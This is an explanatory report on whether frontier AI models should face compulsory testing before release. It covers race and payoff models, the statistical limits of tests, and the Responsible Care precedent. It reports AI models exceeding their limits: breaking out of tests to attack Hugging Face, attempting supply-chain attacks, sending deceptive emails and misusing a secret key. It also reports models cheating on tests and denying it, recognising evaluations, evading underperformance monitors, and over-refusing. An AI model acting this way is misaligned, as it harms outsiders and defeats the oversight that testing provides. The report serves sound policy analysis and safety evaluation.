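# Voluntary standards and compulsory testing before AI models are released

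## Why are AI models released under pressure, and what would a testing rule change?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete to build them, with several Chinese companies close behind. The strongest models can now find and exploit flaws in widely used software or help with laboratory work on viruses. Companies test for such dangers before they offer a model to customers, but a rival may launch first while they do. So far the testing has rested largely on voluntary promises. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about whether companies will keep such promises when they face competition, or whether the law must require testing before release.

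Release means making a model available to people outside the company, whether to a few selected customers or to the public. Internal use means the company using its own model before or without release, including for research on later models. Under a rule that applies at release, a company that postpones a launch can still use the model internally. Pre-deployment testing measures a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour and its safeguards before release. The company's staff can do this testing, or an independent evaluator can. An independent evaluator is a tester or auditor from outside the company, regardless of who pays for the work. Release pressure is the commercial and competitive incentive to launch before testing is complete.

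### From a private policy to a power to block

Testing arrangements differ mainly in who can change the rules and what happens to a company that breaks them. The loosest is a safety framework, a policy in which a company sets out which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and which it can rewrite itself. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, it dropped its promise to halt work on a dangerous model in cases where a competitor had already released a similar one.

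A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law doesn't require a company to make or keep. Breaking it can damage the company's reputation, but there may be no other penalty. Companies may also agree to let a government body test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) reported that the order describes this as a voluntary framework, so a developer may decline.

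An industry standard is a written rule that competing firms share and that someone can check their conduct against. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an AI safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

A testing requirement places a legal duty on a company to test a model, or have an outsider test it, before release. That duty can end with the test, so a company may still be free to launch a model despite alarming results. A power to block is the legal authority to stop a release because of a test result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for both in an essay of 30 November 2026. He wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license, and he wanted to block the training or deployment of models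 that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### What is known about testing time

Competition with Meta, Google and xAI led OpenAI to rush its safety testing, eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in a report published on 11 April 2025. They said the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had gone through six months of tests. Some evaluators now had less than a week, which one current tester called reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

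The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised two complaints about the content of the tests. The first was that OpenAI had committed to checking whether somebody could adapt its models for purposes such as making biological weapons, but had done this only with older and weaker models. Such checks require special datasets, further training and outside experts. The second was that some tests ran on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that the company is still developing. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked about the story for *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an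 OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

The eight people were anonymous, and "six months" and "days" may not measure the same thing. The first may cover all the safety work on GPT-4, and the second only the time that particular testers had with a newer model. OpenAI is also right that a faster test is not necessarily a worse one. But published documents support part of the account. *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which covers the company's tests of the two models it launched that April, reports that METR's work on earlier checkpoints of the models spanned 15 days. METR is a nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. It had more time than testers had in the worst cases in the newspaper report. Even so, in a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote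 that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" with only simple software around the model, and that it expected more effort to bring out higher performance.

Later evidence is mixed. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak bypassed the model's safeguards and unlocked its cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix. However, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not verify the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model to the public anyway. The episode does not prove that OpenAI went ahead because it was in a hurry, but if the launch date had left UK AISI time to repeat its test, the result would have settled whether the fix worked.

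Two months later OpenAI took more care over GPT-5.6 Sol. Its launch announcement described multiple weeks of looking for weaknesses and hardening the system, and the company gave a small group of partners a limited preview, at the US government's request, before the broader release. This time METR had the final checkpoint, but it still failed to get a robust measurement because the model exploited faults in the test tasks so often. More testing time would not obviously have fixed this. METR (2026) estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 11 hours long if attempts that exploited faults counted as failures, and tasks more than 270 hours long if they counted as successes.

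September 2026 shows both the pressure to release models and a company resisting it. According to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models that month, and the main American companies launched or updated at least 10 to 12. The American figure includes variants and smaller versions, so it overstates the number of new frontier models. At the end of the month, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose predecessor had come out less than a month earlier, because internal tests had shown more deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. On that account, OpenAI had little to gain from launching it. It would be harder for a company to hold back a model that customers would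 like but that is dangerous to other people.

How much a delay hurts a company depends on how close its rivals are. In November 2026, WPXI reported Amodei's estimate that American companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to twelve months. He gave the estimate to explain why he called Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks "substantial". If a few months means three, six weeks is about half the gap between American companies. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and the company was delaying training, with no finished model waiting for release.

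### When does testing pay?

Suppose a company has a finished model and can either complete its tests or skip them and launch early. Let G be the gain from early release, in customers, contracts and investment that would otherwise have gone to a rival. Skipping has two costs to set against it. There is a probability q that somebody notices, in which case the company suffers a sanction S: a fine, a cancelled contract, a damaged reputation. The untested model also has an added chance p of causing an accident, and A is the company's own share of the loss. If the company cares only about expected money, it skips whenever G exceeds the sum of the two expected costs. It tests if

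*qS + pA ≥ G*

An example with invented figures shows how a company can serve its own interest and still do great harm. Suppose early release is worth $300 million to the company, but skipping the tests adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion, of which the company would bear $10 billion. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, over three times what the company gains, so the tests are worth the delay. But the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so with no sanction it skips the tests and expects to come out $200 million ahead. To meet the incentive condition, qS, the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction, must reach $200 million. If the chance that somebody notices the skipped tests is one half, the sanction must be $400 million, and if the chance is one in ten, it must be $2 billion.

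Much depends on the company's 10% share of the loss. At 30%, its expected cost would be $300 million and it would need no sanction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives several reasons to expect a low share in AI. Customers cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe, so they cannot pay less for a dangerous one. Many of the people an accident would hurt are not customers. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what one reads online, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. And a company cannot pay out more than it has, which gives it reason to underweight the worst outcomes. In the example, if the company could pay at most $10 billion, an accident ten times as large would raise society's expected loss to $10 billion but leave the company's at $100 million.

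A testing rule can change each part of the inequality. A fine raises S. Inspection, or a duty to publish results, raises q. Liability law raises A, up to the limit of what the company owns. A rule that covers all competitors also lowers G, because no rival can launch while the first company is still testing. No company can achieve this by behaving well on its own. A power to block releases removes most of G, because a company that cannot legally launch without an acceptable result cannot profit from an early release unless it evades the law or launches where the law does not apply.

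Voluntary arrangements rely on reputation to supply S, and losing a customer can in principle hurt a company as much as a fine. But outsiders have to find out that the company skipped a test and then act on it. If the tests in the example removed only half of the added danger, the company's expected saving from running them would fall to $50 million and the required expected sanction would rise to $250 million, while society would get half the benefit. A heavy penalty for skipping a poor test would make companies comply, but it would be bad policy.

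Nobody outside a company knows its G, and the company may not know it either. The condition is useful for showing the direction of a measure's effect, but much less useful for setting a fine.

### When can two companies trust a mutual promise?

How much a company gains by skipping testing depends on what its rival does. Suppose two companies each face the accident risk in the earlier example, again with invented figures. A company that skips while its rival tests gains $300 million from the early launch, as before. A company that tests while its rival skips loses $400 million, since customers who leave may not come back. If both skip, neither gets ahead. Each company that skips also has $100 million in expected accident losses. The table shows each company's expected result in millions of dollars, compared with the case in which both test.

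| What the companies do | No sanction: A, B | Expected sanction of 250: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A skips, B tests | +200, −400 | −50, −400 |
| A tests, B skips | −400, +200 | −400, −50 |
| Both skip | −100, −100 | −350, −350 |

A mutual promise to test fails if there is no penalty for breaking it. If B keeps the promise, A gains 200 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A loses 100 by also breaking it and 400 by keeping it. So A skips testing whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both end up worse off than if both had tested. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

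With an expected sanction of $250 million, A prefers to test if B tests (0 against −50) but still prefers to skip if B skips (−350 against −400). The promise can now hold, but a rumour that one company will skip can break it. This is a Stag Hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each company keeps the promise if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. If the expected sanction were above $300 million, each would do better to test whatever its rival did. Below $200 million, a company would do better to skip even if it were certain that its rival would test. A voluntary agreement backed by some penalty, even a purely commercial one, has its best chance between those two amounts.

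In general, according to Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates if it expects more value from cooperating than from defecting, given how confident it is that its rival will cooperate. Five things make cooperation more likely: more confidence in the rival, a larger benefit when both are careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a company that cuts corners alone, and a worse result when both cut corners. A sanction in the table affects the last two. Regulation and liability work in much the same way, and Askell and colleagues suggested that this is the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety.

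Askell and colleagues presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They acknowledged that real companies do not choose between two clear-cut options, that a company may underinvest in safety without intending to, and that rivals may not be able to tell whether someone has broken an agreement. First movers also do not always have an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and without a reward for being first there is little reason to race. Modeling the race as a single round is probably too pessimistic as well, because companies that meet again can punish a broken promise and reward a kept one. Askell and colleagues noted, however, that repeated interaction helps less if AI progress is so fast that one round decides everything.

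Two competing AI companies may not be better off if both are careful. Researchers have tested people and AI models on a race game whose rules appear in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1.0, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and on average nine. Unsafe choices build up a risk that the company loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each, while two that never do can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding the accident. Below an accident risk of about 13%, therefore, the companies do better if both are reckless, and they have no reason to promise each other anything, however much the accident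 would harm the rest of the world. The same thing happens in the payoff table if the company's own share of the accident loss falls to nothing, so a mutual promise can protect the public only where the companies themselves stand to lose enough.

### The race models and their critics

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team does not care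 who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But it also runs an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with a larger μ, which means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

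Armstrong and colleagues solved two further versions, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which every team knows everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
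| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how capable the teams are generally increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks that it wouldn't have if it didn't know. But when μ and enmity are both low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

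The model has obvious gaps as a guide to release decisions. It describes one race with one finish, whereas companies launch a series of AI models. Askell and colleagues had already suggested that AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead. The model also has no regulator or customer who can punish a careless team, and each team knows exactly how safe its AI is, so testing would reveal nothing new. The teams choose their level of safety only once and cannot react to each other. For this reason, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class the later published version among static games, and they built a model in which the companies do react.

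In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances independently at a steady pace. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means that the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety and waits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can occur, depending on what the firms expect of each other, much as in the Stag Hunt.

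How much restraint costs the firms depends on their profits. As an invented example, suppose that profits grow by 6% a year if both firms race and that safety advances at half the racing speed. Slowing to the pace of safety then costs the firms 3 percentage points of profit growth a year, and both prefer slowing together to racing once racing carries the equivalent of a constant 3% yearly risk of disaster. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to support if the firms also cared about the damage to society.

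*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three motives for the race between AI companies: a preference for profits now, the part of the danger that falls on others, and the contest for a prize that one company wins at another's expense. A testing rule that covered every rival would mainly address the contest, and liability would mainly address the danger to others. Neither would do much about the preference for profits now. Making computing cheaper is not a dependable substitute for a testing rule. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), lower computing prices can help or harm safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as computing power grows.

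The old model and the new one differ on the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took more risks when they knew more about each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint was harder to keep up when a firm could hide its newest capabilities until it deployed them, because it could build a large lead before its rival could respond. In a single race, learning that a rival is close can only make a team hurry. In a continuing race, a firm can respond when it sees that its rival has stopped holding back, and the fear of being seen keeps both in check. The continuing race is closer to an industry that releases several models a year, which favours disclosure. It also means that a test required only at release may come late, after months of internal use that rivals could not see.

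## What can a test before release establish?

A penalty can make a company run a test, but the test itself limits how much safer the public becomes. A model with strong safeguards may still behave badly without being asked to do harm. Tests of ability, safeguards and behaviour each need different access to the model.

### From a named harm to a decision

Testers begin by naming a harm, since nobody can measure safety in general. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a level called Critical for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached that level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Experts in the field can name the harm without access to the model, so they can do it long before there is a model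 to test.

Testers then choose tasks that stand in for the harm. They cannot let a model attack a real company, so UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model starts without login credentials and has to gain administrative control of the network's research section. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

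Next, testers try to draw out the model's full ability. They need a version with its safeguards off, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. They also need a lot of computing power and time. When UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), its results were still improving at that limit. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so a tester who stopped every run after one day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. Each solution used only about $429 of computing.

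To test the safeguards, outsiders need the version that customers will get, with every protection switched on. Testing takes longer as the protections improve. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. Testers given the same amount of time will therefore tend to find fewer of the remaining weaknesses.

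Testers find some weaknesses only after they go beyond the obvious checks. In 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities but at first believed that neither was useful to an attacker. After further analysis, it developed an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A tester with only a few days might have stopped before finding that attack.

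Behaviour tests put the model in situations where breaking a rule would help it finish its task. Testers want to read the model's chain of thought in these tests, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, with fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought for two of them. Apollo had no such access for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

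Finally, the company compares the results with its thresholds and decides what to do. When GPT-6 Astra crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI strengthened its protections and still released the model. It had no formula for the rest of the decision. OpenAI found that the model's chain of thought had become substantially less useful for detecting misconduct, but released it because in other tests it was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. The decision therefore relied heavily on tests of behaviour, which are hard to interpret.

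### How UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for one kind of bad behaviour before its release. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model difficult hacking challenges with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. They tested whether the model would attack outsiders to make progress, for example through a supply-chain attack, in which it would plant malicious code in a free software project that the target relied on.

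UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation where other AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, played the computers, the websites and the people who maintained the software. It switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking, to see what the model itself would do. It wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with a limit of 200 turns per run.

GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage in 29% of runs, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to set up a fake identity, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. Souly and colleagues also added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most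 attacks in early testing, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

The test established that the model would sometimes attack outsiders without being told to, and that clearer instructions made this much rarer but did not stop it. It did not establish how often customers would see such attacks, because UK AISI had written the scenarios to provoke them and the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

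OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result. OpenAI designed it after an incident in July, giving models extremely hard hacking problems and planting an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model therefore looked much safer than the older one in OpenAI's test but more dangerous in UK AISI's, although both tests measured respect for limits during hacking tasks and both ran without the cyber safeguards. OpenAI's test covered two planted services, whereas UK AISI's involved outside software projects, and good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to the other. OpenAI wrote that Astra's result did not show that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

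Better evidence also became public after the launch. OpenAI's system card, published at launch on 3 September, contained results from an earlier version of UK AISI's test, in which the model attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%). UK AISI then made the simulation more realistic and published the 29% figure on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. The results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

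### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when *p* is 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean trials the tester can say with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so it takes about three million clean trials to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses.

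A small test can easily miss rare behavior. In Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. A test of 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of showing no falsification.

The trials must also be independent. UK AISI ran 100 scenarios five times each, which gave about 500 runs but only 100 different situations. If every run had been clean and independent of the others, the results would have put the failure rate below 0.6%. But if the five runs of a scenario always came out the same way, they would count as one trial, and the upper limit would be 3%.

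Errors in marking the answers weaken the result further. Companies increasingly use one AI model to judge another's answers, because people cannot read them all. Business Standard reported that Anthropic, in a paper of 13 November 2026, warned that such judges may overlook harmful information and may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning. If a judge catches only half of the failures, testers can conclude from 300 clean verdicts only that the true failure rate is below 2%, instead of 1%. Testers can check the judge against human reviewers, as Souly and colleagues did.

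Above all, the calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found no misconduct at its highest level of severity. If the tasks were independent trials and all were marked correctly, the true rate would be below about 55 in a million. But OpenAI said the exercise was most useful as a guide to risk inside the company, because customers use the model differently. OpenAI also found 34 cases at the second-highest level, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, GPT-6 Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages, without asking the user.

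People who want to misuse a model are even less like a random sample, because they keep trying until something works. Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading models and reported that single-prompt attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 8% to 88% of the time, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

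Anthropic's November paper made a similar criticism of common safety tests. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply when the user approaches it gradually. A model that refuses every question about suicide also scores well on refusal rate, but may fail somebody who needs help. Anthropic recommended simulating conversations, with a second model playing the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. It also recommended using fresh questions, in case the model had seen the old ones in training, and counting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

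Such tests would narrow the gap with real use, but they would still cover only the harms that somebody thought of. Running more trials helps to find rare failures. UK AISI has released a tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Some failures are too rare to find this way, so companies have to watch for them after release. OpenAI, for example, automatically monitors customers' use of GPT-6 Astra wherever the model operates other software.

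### Models that outgrow the tests

A test also cannot measure the limit of a model's ability once the model passes all of it. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation. In December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the simulation in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. These results can show that both newer models are stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how far their ability extends beyond the test.

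AI models keep improving while people build tests for them. UK AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models did significantly better than that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the estimated rate, the length would double in roughly the time it took to build Zero Energy.

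Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 11 hours and more than 270 hours, differed only in how METR counted the attempts that exploited faults. If a legal threshold fell between those estimates, it would be unclear whether the model had crossed it. UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often didn't admit it when questioned afterwards. UK AISI reads the records of its capability tests by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate the published results, but this takes staff time and works only if the reviewers recognise the cheating.

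A model might deliberately underperform on a test. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this, the model could sometimes evade monitors built to catch it. OpenAI did not report that the model underperforms without being told to. But if monitors can miss deliberate failure, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Tests can also overstate danger. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. UK AISI plans to fix the network's isolation and to test models from both outside and inside it.

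Another answer is to use real software. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has models attack current commercial products, with no planted flaw and no known route to success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on the easy tasks of 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Tasks like these leave more room for scores to rise as models improve, because the difficulty doesn't depend on what a designer could think of.

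### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it usually does, which makes the result weak evidence of its usual behaviour. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. In a version of the data-labelling task where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, GPT-6 Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of thumb above, that would put the failure rate below 0.015%. Yet Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's behaviour either way, because the model recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

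Recognizing a simulation does not always make a model behave better. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave as a reason for attacking that its surroundings were not real, so some of the 29% may reflect a belief that nobody could get hurt. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong. It called a string fake for having 63 characters, but the string had 64. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them, a mistake that is dangerous regardless of a model's test scores.

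Replaying real work is one remedy, because it gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, far below the rates in Apollo's scenarios. The imitation wasn't perfect. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When OpenAI compared only the cases in which neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor had shown awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which makes it less likely that recognizing the test explains the improvement.

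All these figures count only the awareness that a model puts into words. GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than earlier models and can do more without writing one. If that trend continues, the measured rate of recognition could fall while the real rate rises. OpenAI is looking into methods that examine a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning, but it has not said that these methods can yet replace reading the written reasoning.

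### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI says the incident centered on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking tasks. It later designed a test with similar problems and a forbidden target. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and the chance of contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs, compared with under 4% for GPT-6 Astra.

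The attack came from inside the company during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered that test. Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's response, because American frontier models from other companies refused to help it analyse the attack. It used an open Chinese model instead.

Other testers also had failures that summer. A faulty setup left an outside test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. UK AISI then found that models in its own tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails.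 The attempts failed and UK AISI knew of no real harm, according to its technical report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

UK AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. It had named the networks they could attack but had not told them what they could and could not do online, according to OpenAI's account of the incident. A live connection makes a test more realistic, but it also lets a model reach people who never agreed to take part. A closed simulation protects those people, but the model may recognise that it is in one. UK AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy. It simulated the internet for the supply-chain tests and used a further set of 100 simulated scenarios to study how common Mythos 5's conduct was, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes.

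After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved some of its checks earlier. A model in the GPT-6 Astra family now has to pass a behaviour test before staff can use it widely, and even then its use is restricted at first. OpenAI monitors the model's work with software tools during training and testing, and the monitoring can alert a person who can stop it. OpenAI also paused a large training run until new security requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

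Outside evaluators can test for some of the dangers of internal use as well. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes one such test, which simulates work inside an AI company. AISI found no sabotage by GPT-6 Astra, although the limits of simulation apply here too. To be useful, the test has to come before the company relies on the model for its research, which may be months before release. Testing that early would delay the company's work on later models, while testing at release largely avoids this delay.

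## What happened when the chemical industry policed itself without penalties?

A good test protects nobody if a company skips it or runs it badly, so it matters whether companies keep a promise to be careful when nobody can punish them for breaking it. The American chemical industry has had a program of this kind, called Responsible Care, since 1989. American law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so economists could check whether companies that joined became cleaner than those that did not.

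### What members had to do

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the American public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

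The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, and each had to adopt the programme or leave the association. In a chapter on trade association codes, Nash observed that associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

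Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, accidents at plants, workers' health, emergency planning, transport and the later use of products. They specified which functions companies should perform and which specialists they should employ, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

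Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote their paper. It offered help to slow members, and one of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules partly explain the lack of penalties, since they often limit how far competitors can penalise each other for breaking a joint agreement. In terms of the incentive condition, a member that did little was unlikely to be caught and faced hardly any sanction beyond embarrassment in front of other chief executives.

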